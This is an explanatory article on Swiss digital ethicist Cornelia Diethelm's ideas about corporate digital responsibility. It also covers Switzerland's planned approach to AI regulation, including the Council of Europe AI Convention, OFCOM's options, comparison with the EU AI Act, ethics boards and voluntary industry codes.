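# Cornelia Diethelm on how Switzerland should regulate artificial intelligence

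## Cornelia Diethelm and the Swiss plan for AI rules

Cornelia Diethelm is a Swiss specialist in digital ethics, the study of which uses of data and technology a society should accept. In 2018 Diethelm founded the Centre for Digital Responsibility (CDR), the first Swiss think tank for digital ethics according to *Machine* (2019), a video interview from the Swiss bank Vontobel. The CDR works for companies and organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In Unic's undated *Interview with Cornelia Diethelm*, Diethelm says it offers them a monthly trend report called "Digitale Ethik", an annual conference called "Shift", talks, expertise and consulting. SocietyByte's *Digital & AI Literacy as a Pillar of Digital Responsibility* (2023), an account of one such conference, names Diethelm as its organiser.

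In the Unic interview, Diethelm mentions running a new study programme and a digital ethics seminar at HWZ, a business school in Zurich. In *Digitale Ethik*, a white paper for the school, Diethelm and Sennhauser (2019) argued that a society must decide which new technical possibilities to use and which to give up because they conflict with its values. It is unclear whether Diethelm still teaches at HWZ. The most recent source on Diethelm's roles, HR Festival's speaker page *Cornelia Diethelm* (2026), lists Diethelm as owner and managing director of Shifting Society AG. Diethelm's event at the festival, a live podcast on 25 March, dealt with discrimination, opaque systems and false promises as reasons why AI quickly becomes a risk.

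The common subject of this work is digital responsibility, meaning what a company owes people when it uses data and AI, including duties that no law imposes. How many of these duties Swiss law will impose is still open. Switzerland has no single law that covers AI in all sectors. The main example of such a law is the EU AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decided instead to join the AI Convention, a 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Most other changes are to come through amendments to existing laws for individual sectors. For example, the revision of the federal act on police information systems brings the act into line with data protection law and already refers to AI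 applications. Diethelm has made no known public statement on the Federal Council's decision.

### From the 2019 finding to the 2023 mandate

In 2018, the Federal Council set up a working group on AI with members from several departments. A year later, the group concluded that Switzerland was in a good position and that the general legal framework was in principle sufficient, but that certain areas of application needed considerable clarification and action. In 2020, the government issued seven guidelines on AI, but they serve as a frame of reference only for the federal administration.

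By 2023 AI technology had advanced, and the Council of Europe and the EU were negotiating rules for it. Members of parliament and civil society groups were asking the Swiss government to clarify the legal position. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council therefore instructed the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the Europe Division of the foreign ministry to set out possible approaches to regulating AI by the end of 2024. The mandate left the outcome open but required the two offices to build on existing Swiss law, look for approaches compatible with both the AI Convention and the EU AI Act, pay particular attention to fundamental rights, and assess what each approach would mean for budgets and institutions. It excluded cantonal law, education, infrastructure and security.

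The result was OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), which kept much of the 2019 finding. The federal legal analysis published with it concluded that Swiss law applies in full to AI. Liability law, for instance, has open general clauses that let courts reach fair results in new cases, and strict liability in road traffic and aviation already covers self-driving cars and drones. Criminal law is technology-neutral, so it can apply to an offender who deliberately uses an AI system, although dividing responsibility between manufacturer and user is harder.

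The gaps lay in copyright, product liability and labour law. Lawyers dispute whether copyright applies at all to training an AI system on protected works. The Product Liability Act needs modernising, and software that helps to choose job applicants raises problems of transparency, discrimination and data protection that labour law does not fully address. These last problems also arise well beyond the workplace, which weakens the case for handling them one statute at a time. OFCOM surveyed 66 federal offices in spring 2024, and 41 replied. A majority of these thought a purely sectoral approach insufficient, and 80% saw room for an overarching one. They feared that sectors would regulate at different speeds and adopt contradictory rules. The survey measures administrators' opinions rather than harm, but these offices would have to write the sectoral rules.

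### What the AI Convention requires

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024, after negotiations among 57 countries under a Swiss chair. It is the first intergovernmental agreement on AI that binds its parties. A state that joins must protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law through the whole lifecycle of AI systems. The treaty sets out principles for this:

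- respect for people's dignity and their freedom to decide for themselves
- openness about AI systems, and oversight of them
- someone who answers for the harm a system does
- equal treatment, without discrimination
- protection of personal data and private life
- systems that work reliably
- room to innovate safely.

States must also give people legal remedies and procedural safeguards, and must have a way to assess the risks and harmful effects of AI systems.

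States can largely choose how to do all this, whether through laws, administrative rules or other measures, but they should adjust the measures to the severity and probability of the harm. The treaty requires states to consider whether they need bans or moratoria on particular uses of AI, but it bans none itself. It does not cover national defence or most research and development, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security.

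The treaty's distinction between public authorities and private actors is important for companies. Its provisions apply directly to authorities' use of AI. For private actors, a state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, and must declare which measures it intends to take. Under the Swiss legal analysis's narrow reading, the treaty covers relations between private parties only where fundamental rights have "horizontal effect". Fundamental rights ordinarily protect a person against the state. Where they have direct horizontal effect, one private party can enforce them against another without a further statute. Where the effect is indirect, they apply between private parties only through a rule of private law. An employee ranked by an employer's software would then rely on that rule, not on the constitution itself.

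OFCOM concluded that, even on this narrow reading, self-regulation by the private sector would not meet the treaty's obligations without government measures. If Switzerland joins the AI Convention, it can therefore still spare companies a good deal of regulation, but it cannot leave them entirely to their own codes of conduct.

### The options and their price

OFCOM laid out a ladder of approaches, each including what the one below it contains.

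The least far-reaching option was to carry on as before. Each specialist authority would amend the laws of its own sector when it saw a need, and Switzerland would not ratify the AI Convention. This would address problems where they occur, require no new institution and probably cost least. OFCOM's objections concern issues common to all sectors, above all whether people can tell that an AI system took part in a decision and how it reached its result. Separate authorities would probably create more legislative work and arrive at different solutions. Gaps could remain, protection of fundamental rights could come too late, and public trust could suffer.

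The middle option adds ratification of the AI Convention, with either a minimum or a more extensive implementation. Sectoral work would continue, but the federal government would coordinate it and legislate across sectors where the treaty requires it. OFCOM expected more legal certainty, fewer inconsistencies and a level of protection that matches the international standard. It also thought ratification would show the public that the government takes the risks seriously. The drawback is new duties, mainly for the state under a minimum implementation and for businesses as well under a more extensive one.

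The most extensive option combined ratification with product rules modelled on the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they reach the market. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems face none. To be compatible, Switzerland would have to copy these risk levels closely, probably in a separate law.

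Swiss rules equivalent to the EU AI Act are attractive because they could make trade easier. Under a mutual recognition agreement, a Swiss body can certify many industrial products for both the Swiss and EU markets. The agreement covers about two thirds of Swiss-EU industrial trade by value, and the Act affects 12 of its 20 product sectors when the products contain AI. OFCOM expected exporters in those sectors to need a second assessment, by a body in the EU, from August 2027. Equivalent Swiss rules could remove that requirement, but only if the EU also agreed to extend the agreement, which OFCOM thought possible in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, Switzerland would have the duties under the new rules without easier access to the EU market.

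Firms that sell only in Switzerland would also bear the costs, since their systems would have to meet EU standards too. Imports from countries without such rules could face new barriers. OFCOM declined to estimate the Swiss cost of any of the approaches, but for this one it cited the EU's own impact assessment as a reference point. That assessment put the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Compliance assessments could add another 2–5%. Swiss companies already active in the EU would probably pay little extra, because the EU AI Act covers them whatever Switzerland does. The Act applies to a Swiss provider even when only the output of its system is used in the EU.

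### The choice of February 2025 and the laws it affects

The Federal Council took the middle course and kept as much of the sectoral tradition as the treaty allows. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that general rules are to apply only in areas that affect fundamental rights, while other legal changes are to be sector-specific as far as possible. Non-binding measures, such as industry guidelines and voluntary commitments, are to supplement the law. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* reported in the week of the decision that the government was "not yet" opting for stricter rules like the EU's, so it could still adopt them later.

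According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision in particular. These subjects follow from a comparison of the treaty with existing Swiss law. Swiss law already seems to satisfy the articles on democratic processes and public consultation, but it falls short on transparency and oversight, safe innovation, remedies and procedural safeguards. It also has no general framework for managing the risks and impacts of AI systems, and no general mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty.

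Data protection is the most developed of the four subjects. The revised Data Protection Act has been in force since September 2023, and OFCOM judged its provisions sufficient for the time being. But an AI system can link separate data sets and infer personal details from data that are not personal, which makes it hard to say what a person has consented to. The act also requires companies and authorities to inform people when a machine alone has taken a decision about them. An employer who lets software rank applicants and then makes the final choice may fall outside this rule. OFCOM suggested extending the duty to partly automated decisions.

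The rules for public bodies and private actors differ more on discrimination. The constitution already forbids public bodies to discriminate, but the law covers discrimination by private actors only in some areas. Whether the bill closes that gap depends on how far the government goes in implementing the treaty. The options OFCOM outlined differ most in what they would require of companies.

| Subject | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
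|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems used by the state | Possibly those of private actors too |
| Non-discrimination | No extension of fundamental rights guarantees | Possibly new rights and duties, with stronger protection against private discrimination |
| Risk and impact assessment | Public bodies and a limited circle of private actors | A wider circle of private actors, more detail, possibly confirmation by an authority |
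| Supervision | Existing authorities, with new powers mainly to investigate | Possibly powers to issue decisions or impose sanctions |
| Federal coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new coordination office |

The existing authorities include FINMA, which supervises financial markets, and the federal data protection commissioner. The Chancellery's list of subjects does not show which column the bill will follow. A company could have to register its systems and answer to an authority that can punish it, or it could face little more than a wider duty to inform.

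### Signature, ratification and the missing draft

Switzerland signed the AI Convention on 27 March 2025. The law firm Wenger Vieli noted in *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an* (2025) that the country had not yet ratified it. Signing expresses an intention to join, but a state is bound only once it ratifies. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), a leaflet from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), blurs this distinction by advising public administrations to prepare for the "ratified" treaty. It also advises them to follow a consultation that it describes as under way, but the government had not opened that consultation by the end of October 2026.

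The government must still publish a draft and hold a consultation, in which cantons, parties and associations comment on the bill before it goes to parliament. It then sends parliament a dispatch, which formally explains and proposes the measure. If parliament approves ratification, opponents can demand a popular vote, because the treaty is subject to an optional referendum. The cantons would have to implement the treaty within their own powers.

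The justice ministry was to have the draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026, and the Chancellery's page still gives that date, but the consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine. On 5 October, Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported that the Federal Council was still preparing the consultation. It also reported on a new parliamentary group on AI. Nearly 30 of the 246 members of the two chambers have joined, and they want to learn how the technology works before they decide on its rules. On 28 October, the government took note of the state of the work and confirmed that it would combine binding law with voluntary measures, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026).

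That day, OFCOM published an interim report on measures in the various sectors, based on surveys of all federal offices, and a guide for associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code. The draft law that will set companies' duties and their supervisors' powers is still with the Federal Office of Justice. A consultation, a parliamentary debate and perhaps a referendum will follow, so the new duties are unlikely to take effect before 2028.

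## What digital responsibility asks of companies beyond the law

Until then, a Swiss company's use of AI depends on existing law and the limits it sets for itself. Diethelm writes mostly about these self-imposed limits. The fullest account of digital responsibility is the 2019 white paper for HWZ, which she wrote with Peter Sennhauser of the firm Swissreporter.

### Choosing what to leave undone

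Diethelm and Sennhauser distinguish morality, the conventions by which a society tells right from wrong, from ethics, which examines those conventions and gives reasons for keeping or changing them. New technology has always shifted morality, but earlier changes came slowly enough for people to grow into new roles. Now anyone with a clever idea can use the internet, data and AI to try it out at once. Because of this speed, Diethelm and Sennhauser call for a deliberate choice.

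Diethelm and Sennhauser use eight values from a Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences study of big data as reference points: privacy, non-discrimination, informational self-determination (a person's say over the use of their data), control of one's digital identity, contextual integrity (data stay in the setting in which a person shared them), property and copyright, solidarity, and transparency. Data protection law serves several of these values but does little for solidarity. In insurance, for example, people pool their money because nobody knows who will suffer the loss. An insurer that could calculate each person's risk might destroy the reason for pooling, even if its data were accurate and obtained with consent. Health insurers could in theory add bonuses and penalties for diet or gym visits until everyone carried their own risk. Diethelm and Sennhauser therefore think a company must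 ask how a product affects the values people hold, in addition to assessing its risks.

They find a second gap between law and responsibility in privacy notices. An app may send sensitive data to the United States, and its provider has probably told customers so, but most people click the notice away. The notice meets the legal requirement but doesn't work in everyday life. In another of their examples, the Swiss bank PostFinance and the telecoms company Swisscom computed voiceprints from customer service calls, and only 8% of customers opted out. The rest may have accepted the practice or not known about it, and a company that cared only about compliance would have no reason to find out which. The white paper advises individuals to study such notices carefully and say no where necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the observation that hardly anyone reads them.

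Diethelm and Sennhauser write that the market alone cannot meet all the new challenges and that society must answer some of the questions politically. But they want careful regulation that does not stifle useful innovation. They ask which practices need rules and which need only a social consensus, and leave the answer to public debate. Their proposals for government include a federal commission on digital ethics to advise the Federal Council and follow developments in the EU, ethical principles for public bodies in fields such as health and security, and more powers and resources for data protection commissioners. They also want public money for independent civil society groups, so that non-commercial interests are heard.

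They believe each company should write a data strategy that states what it will do and what it will deliberately not do. Someone inside the company should be responsible for digital ethics, and staff should be trained in it. For larger projects, the company should consult an independent ethics board and have outsiders test whether customers accept the product.

### A higher price for the same book

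In *Digital responsibility*, an article for a Swiss Post website, Diethelm (2019) applied the idea to shops that set a separate price for each customer. In her example, software classifies a visitor by purchasing power, and the shop charges that visitor more for a book than it charges a neighbour. In a similar example from the white paper, an airline's system detects that a traveller is using an expensive computer and has just looked at several luxury hotels, so it quotes a higher fare.

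Diethelm says that complying with data protection comes first and that ethical questions remain after it. She does not discuss whether such prices are lawful, so the legal points that follow are inference. Data protection law mainly governs how a shop obtains and uses personal data and what it tells the customer. A shop that follows those rules may still be free to charge a wealthy customer more, because the law on private discrimination has gaps.

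Diethelm argues that prices that serve only to maximise profit are unfair because they come at customers' expense. She finds it especially questionable to hide cheap offers from wealthy customers or to quote an extortionate price to someone who needs a product urgently. Most people accept a changing price when they understand the reason, as with a day pass that costs more in good weather. Diethelm and Sennhauser give the further example of a strawberry slice that a supermarket sells at half price on the evening of its expiry date. They cite an HWZ study in which customers were willing to accept such dynamic prices if they could see how they were set.

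Profit alone cannot explain the difference between a personal price and the changing price of a day pass, because the seller of the day pass wants profit too. But everyone who wants a pass that day sees the same price, can guess the reason for it and can come back on a rainy day, when the pass is cheaper. A customer with a personal price usually does not know that it is personal. Diethelm's objection is therefore stronger against secrecy than against unequal prices as such. Student discounts also depend on purchasing power, and few people resent them. Her objection also does not settle whether a shop may openly charge the rich more so that it can charge the poor less.

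Diethelm advises companies to use new pricing models proportionately, so that they do not endanger good customer relations. More generally, she says companies should consider which data they want to collect and why, and set internal guidelines and quality criteria for automated decisions. Much of this advice appeals to a company's own interest, and that appeal works only if customers notice what the company is doing.

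In 2023 Diethelm made a similar argument about people analytics, the analysis of data about employees. According to SocietyByte's paraphrase, a company should make clear why it uses the technology, who benefits and which values guide it. Diethelm compared Amazon and Swiss Post, which both work in logistics but handle people analytics quite differently.

### Who decides inside the company

Diethelm would have a standing committee apply these tests to actual projects. She describes it in her chapter on ethics boards in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), a German collection on corporate digital responsibility. The push for such a committee usually comes from staff in compliance, data protection, data management or innovation. The committee must weigh marketing managers' wish to know as much as possible about customers against data protection officers'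 wish to protect the company's reputation.

The board is meant to settle such questions quickly and systematically, and to build up knowledge for the rest of the company to use. Diethelm also favours having a board because employees know far more about the technology than customers do, and often more than authorities and politicians, so outsiders may be unable to spot a problem. Members should have the trust of management and colleagues. Companies make sure that several members deal directly with customers, and they include the corporate social responsibility department, which has links to other groups outside the firm.

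Powers differ a good deal from one company to the next. At Swisscom, which set out six ethical values in 2019, a project that raises doubts goes to a hearing before the data ethics board:

1. The project team explains how it has applied the values. The burden of proof lies with the team.
2. The board members withdraw and vote. Nobody may abstain, and individual votes stay secret.
3. The team hears the recommendation on the spot, including any changes the board wants.
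4. If the team refuses to make them, senior management decides.

At the insurer Mobiliar, a 13-member board sets principles and advises project teams, relying on personal contact and persuasion. The drug company Novartis has used an outside committee since mid-2017, with a network of more than 30 bioethicists, patient advocates, doctors and other specialists. At first the committee advised on doctors' requests to give a drug that was close to approval to a patient with no other treatment option. It now gets questions about the reuse of patient data in research more often. Diethelm describes no board that can stop a project against the will of senior management.

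In the chapter, Diethelm expects members of internal boards to take their cue from the highest-ranking person in the room and avoid opinions that could harm their careers. People who bring in revenue also carry more weight than people in advisory posts. Outsiders are independent, bring methods for judging complex technology and are more credible to the public than a company that assesses itself. Diethelm therefore recommends an internal board, ideally alongside an external one, and predicted in 2020 that more companies would set up external boards. But the independence of these boards can reduce their influence. The external panels at SAP and Microsoft discussed the opportunities and dangers of AI but did not judge specific projects.

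Diethelm's evidence that ethics pays comes from Avanade, a joint venture of Microsoft and Accenture. Avanade won new customers after it began to speak openly about digital ethics. The chapter estimates the extra revenue in Switzerland at 5–10% for 2018 but doesn't explain the estimate. Avanade had also turned down questionable contracts, which is more telling because refusing work costs money.

### How far Swiss companies have come

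The Ethos Foundation, which represents pension funds and other institutional investors, has tried to measure digital responsibility. Among other things, it expects companies to adopt a digital responsibility code and follow ethical principles for AI. In an analysis of 40 companies, reported by SocietyByte in 2023, the average score was 23 out of 100, up from 11 in 2021. The average for the use of AI was 13.9. Swisscom scored 87, which is consistent with Diethelm's high opinion of its procedure, but the board may not be the reason for the score.

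Ethos interviewed Diethelm for a podcast on 22 April 2024. In the written introduction, Ethos (2024) calls the picture among Swiss companies "rather disappointing" once marketing promises are set aside. It also divides responsibility into two layers, one for every company that uses digital tools and another for those that develop them. These are Ethos's own views, and the only view the introduction attributes to Diethelm, in paraphrase, is that digital tools pose countless challenges for businesses. Ethos's standards cannot be assumed to be Diethelm's either. *Digitale Verantwortung der Unternehmen* (2020), Ethos's paper on the subject, credits work led by Jean-Henry Morin, Johan Rochel and Eva Thelisson. Diethelm does have a connection to Ethos, since the biography in the Bertelsmann volume lists a seat on the Ethos foundation's board.

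### The government's voluntary measures

The Federal Council also wanted a plan by the end of 2026 for the non-binding measures that are to supplement the bill. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page by BAKOM (OFCOM in English), the bill and these measures together should make the legal framework safer while still allowing AI to develop rapidly.

On 10 February 2026 the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board, where ministers meet people from business, research, politics and civil society, discussed what these measures could be. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) lists codes of ethics, standards and voluntary commitments by individual industries. The media and energy industries presented their views on self-regulation. Albert Rösti, the minister who chaired the meeting, called transparency and traceability essential to public confidence and said that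 room for innovation must not compromise fundamental rights. Participants broadly welcomed the mix of law and voluntary measures.

The media industry produced a code three months later. Its signatories remain responsible for everything they publish, with or without AI, and must train their staff and tell the public how they use AI, as Bluewin's *Swiss media adopt a code of conduct on AI* (2026) reports. Audiences must be able to recognise content that is entirely AI-generated or that nobody has reviewed, according to Sperlich, in *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*. They must also be able to recognise chatbots that they could mistake for a person. Complaints go first to the media company. Serious or unresolved ones then go to an independent ombudsman's office, which will publish an annual report. Companies can also earn a certificate through WEMF's *Responsible AI Audit*, which reviews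 their use of AI every year.

Sperlich calls the code binding. It does bind those who sign it, but no court or authority enforces it as law, and neither Sperlich nor Bluewin mentions fines. By the standards of Diethelm's chapter, the code does well on independence, because complaints can be taken outside the company. Diethelm has made no known comment on the code. The media are also a favourable case for self-regulation, because a newspaper depends on its readers' trust and loses little by labelling an AI-generated picture. By contrast, a shop that earns more from secret personal prices would give up income by disclosing them.

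### When restraint costs money

In *Which AI do we want?*, Angela Müller and Estelle Pannatier of the civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch CH argue that fundamental rights and democracy should not depend on the discretion of tech companies. Platforms design their algorithms to keep people's attention for as long as possible because this raises profits, and the public must be able to hold platforms to account when they accept harm for profit. Müller and Pannatier want legal measures, including oversight and access to legal remedies, as well as education and research.

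At Diethelm's 2023 conference, Markus Zimmer of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences presented a study of manipulative website designs. People noticed the manipulation, but this did not change their intention to buy from the company or recommend it. If customers do not punish manipulation, companies have much less commercial reason to avoid it. Ethics guidelines do not prove that a company shows restraint, either. In another chapter of the Bertelsmann Stiftung volume, Pauer, Stoppelkamp and Becke cite a survey by the consultancy PwC in which over 60% of companies had guidelines on digital ethics, but only about a quarter considered ethics when setting their direction.

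*Digital Ethics* (Surber, 2020), the article that contains the Unic interview, quotes Diethelm's warning against "ethics washing", in which a company talks about ethics without acting on it. Diethelm said this destroys trust and naturally leads to regulation, but that voluntary obligations take effect much faster against unethical practices and are much more efficient in many areas. Advisory board participants made the same point about speed in 2026, since legislation usually takes several years.

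Speed is the best argument for voluntary measures, but it supports them only as a supplement to law. SIX, which runs the Swiss stock exchange, likewise asks for binding rules together with industry standards and self-regulation. Pauer, Stoppelkamp and Becke go further and recommend self-regulation partly to prevent excessive legislation. That is risky, because a company that adopts a code to avoid legislation has less reason to honour it once the threat has passed.

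An example from Diethelm's chapter shows how much a credible threat or a large customer can matter. American technology suppliers agreed to obey the Swiss data protection act when Swiss schools use their products, but only after long negotiations in which Switzerland used its bargaining power as a public buyer. Diethelm cites the schools as proof that ethical conduct wins business for technology firms, though the suppliers agreed only to comply with the law.

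No new AI law backs the media code yet. Companies are to apply it by the end of 2026, before the consultation on the binding rules opens. Until parliament acts, the ombudsman's annual reports will be the first public evidence of whether signatories follow the code when it is inconvenient.

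## Whether Switzerland needs a general AI law

Diethelm has made no known public statement on the government's review, the AI Convention, the EU AI Act or a general AI law, so the debate described below is between other people.

The Federal Office of Justice brought much of that debate together on 27 October 2025, at a working day on how to implement the treaty. Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) is the preparatory material for the event. The sessions covered nine subjects, including red lines, automated decisions, supervision and codes of conduct. The office's list of participants includes members of parliament, cantons, banks, a trade union, Google, Microsoft, the business federation economiesuisse, the digital association digitalswitzerland and AlgorithmWatch. It does not include Diethelm, the CDR, Shifting Society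 or HWZ.

On the day of the February decision, economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) welcomed the plan to rely on existing law and adapt it only selectively. In parliament, a critic asked whether the government might water down an already weak plan. According to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, the Federal Council replied that the treaty affected the private sector and that it would examine suitable measures against risks to fundamental rights. It would not adopt the EU AI Act directly, but sectoral or product safety rules remained possible. It considered specific bans premature.

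### Shared risks, different uses

The case for a general law starts with risks that recur across sectors. BAKOM's overview of sectoral rules, part of the 2025 review, found that sectors face similar problems with AI: decisions that people cannot trace, data protection and discrimination. A bank that refuses a loan and an insurer that refuses cover owe the customer much the same explanation, but separate amendments to banking and insurance law could give one customer a weaker right to it than the other.

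Opponents reply that the risk depends on how AI is used. BAKOM's overview partly supports them, because it found that the importance of each problem differs by sector. economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2025) asks for isolated changes to existing laws, as flexible as possible, and warns against premature or excessive rules. This objection is strong against detailed technical requirements, since software that reads X-rays needs different tests from software that recommends wine. It is weaker against a basic duty to tell people that AI was used in a decision about them.

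The law scholars Braun Binder, Volz and Thouvenin (2024) propose a way between the two in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*. They combine general and sector-specific rules that are technology-neutral and aimed at concrete harms. The general rules need not be specific to AI. For instance, a ban on discrimination by private companies could cover both a prejudiced recruiter and a faulty program, whether or not the program counts as AI.

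### What existing law leaves open

Supporters of the government's course point out that Swiss law already applies to AI, as the federal legal analysis found. AI is therefore not unregulated, but existing law may still not protect people well enough. For example, if a statute covers discrimination by private parties only in some areas, it does not cover their discriminatory use of AI in other areas.

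Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH wants binding conditions both for AI companies, before their products reach the market, and for those who use AI. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, an interview by Heimann, she bases her argument on the power of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose tools public administrations, schools, media and companies can hardly avoid. This is a better argument for cross-sector rules than the number of gaps, because an amendment to school law, for example, binds the school but has much less effect on its supplier. Müller's conditions could still be spread across several laws instead of one. She also wants publicly funded alternatives to Big Tech's AI and support for journalism, neither of which a general AI law would provide by itself.

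Müller blames intensive lobbying for the Swiss delay. Businesses have publicly argued for restraint, and so has at least one canton, Zurich, whose government wants it to become a global AI hub. Netzwoche interviewed the head of that government, Carmen Walker Späh, in *Warum Zürich für eine möglichst schlanke KI-Regulierung kämpft* (2026). But the preference for existing law goes back at least to the federal working group of 2019, so lobbying over the current bill probably doesn't fully explain the delay.

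digitalswitzerland is harder to place. digitalswitzerland's *Shaping Switzerland's path to AI governance* describes an event with ETH Zurich at which 70 people from business, science and government discussed an "innovation-friendly and pragmatic approach". Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU AI Act, spoke about the trade-offs in drafting it. A supporter and an opponent of a general law could both accept that description of the goal.

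### Exporters and small firms

The trade argument is that many Swiss companies must follow EU rules anyway, so an equivalent Swiss law would require little more of them. Swisscom's *AI regulation and Governance* likewise says the EU AI Act can matter to Swiss companies. The premise is sound for exporters, but it is a weak reason to copy the EU law. A Swiss copy would help exporters only if the EU recognised it, and its costs would fall mainly on companies that sell in Switzerland.

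The EU rules are also changing. Ibrahim reports in *EU backslides on AI rules* that the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in late 2025. Swiss digital policy often follows the EU's, and if Switzerland had copied the Act, parliament would have had to choose between amending a new law and keeping earlier deadlines than the EU's.

How much a general law would burden small firms depends on whom it covers. According to Ethos' *Face au numérique, l'heure des choix* (2024), almost all small and medium-sized companies use digital tools, so a law with duties for every user of AI could affect even very small firms. The EU model is narrower. It leaves minimal-risk uses alone, and for high-risk systems it places most duties on providers and only a few on the companies that deploy them, as the law firm Vischer (2024) explains. Under that model, a small firm that buys a high-risk system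 would have some work to do, but a start-up that builds one would have much more, so the objection that regulation burdens small firms is most convincing for these start-ups.

### An employer ranks job applicants

Hiring is a useful test because Diethelm has returned to it over the years. In 2019 Diethelm cited Amazon, which had to admit that its AI-supported selection process discriminated against women, and questioned whether employers should analyse applicants' voices or faces at all. In Netzwoche's *Wo Responsible AI heute noch zu kurz greift* (2026), an interview of 14 October, she mentions well-qualified people whom a recruitment process screens out. Her explanation is that companies write fine documents quickly but often do not take the time to assess a new use of AI as a whole. (The magazine introduces her as a lecturer at HWZ, so she evidently still teaches there.)

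Asked whether her attitude to AI had changed in the past two years, Diethelm said that it remains a technology whose use people must decide on. But she now finds it urgent that managers and employees understand AI better and think critically about it. People who do not know the basics of how it works trust its results too much or use it where it does not belong. She also wants companies to have an ethical guideline for AI, and says that humans remain responsible for the result and for any harm.

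Suppose a Swiss company receives 200 job applications. Software ranks them and puts a qualified woman in 140th place. A recruiter reads only the top 20, and the company hires one of those applicants.

Switzerland's Data Protection Act requires the company to inform the applicant if a machine alone made the decision. She could argue that it did, since nobody read her application. If the recruiter had skimmed all 200 applications with the ranking alongside, her argument would be much weaker, though the ranking might have influenced the result just as much. The Gender Equality Act forbids private employers to discriminate by sex in hiring, but she would first have to suspect that the software did so. An applicant whom the software marked down for age has no comparable statute to rely on.

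The AI Convention gives her nothing to use against the company until Switzerland ratifies it. After that, her position would depend on the Swiss bill implementing it, and a minimum implementation might not even require the company to assess the software's risks.

The EU AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. The provider must manage the software's quality and risks, document it and declare that it conforms to the rules. The employer must have competent people oversee it and must tell applicants about its use, even if it only assists a human decision. The Act would cover this Swiss company if, for example, it used the ranking to fill a post at a branch in Germany, but not if the post were in Zurich and had no link to the EU. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act, so an employer cannot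 rely on that date and needs to check the amended timetable.

Voice and face analysis also raises a problem of consent. At Diethelm's 2023 conference, Laetitia Rameler presented a study for TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, that covered software for analysing job applicants' emotions. According to SocietyByte, one question was whether people feel free to refuse when the other side has more power. An applicant who wants the job is unlikely to feel free to refuse, so consent is a poor safeguard. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Federal Council considers specific bans premature.

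Switzerland could close the most obvious gap in the ranking example without a general AI law. OFCOM suggests extending the duty to inform to partly automated decisions, which would give the woman in 140th place much the same notice as the EU AI Act. This would mean amending the data protection law, which already covers every sector. Protection against discrimination by private parties would take a separate change, which parliament could also make without referring to AI in the law.
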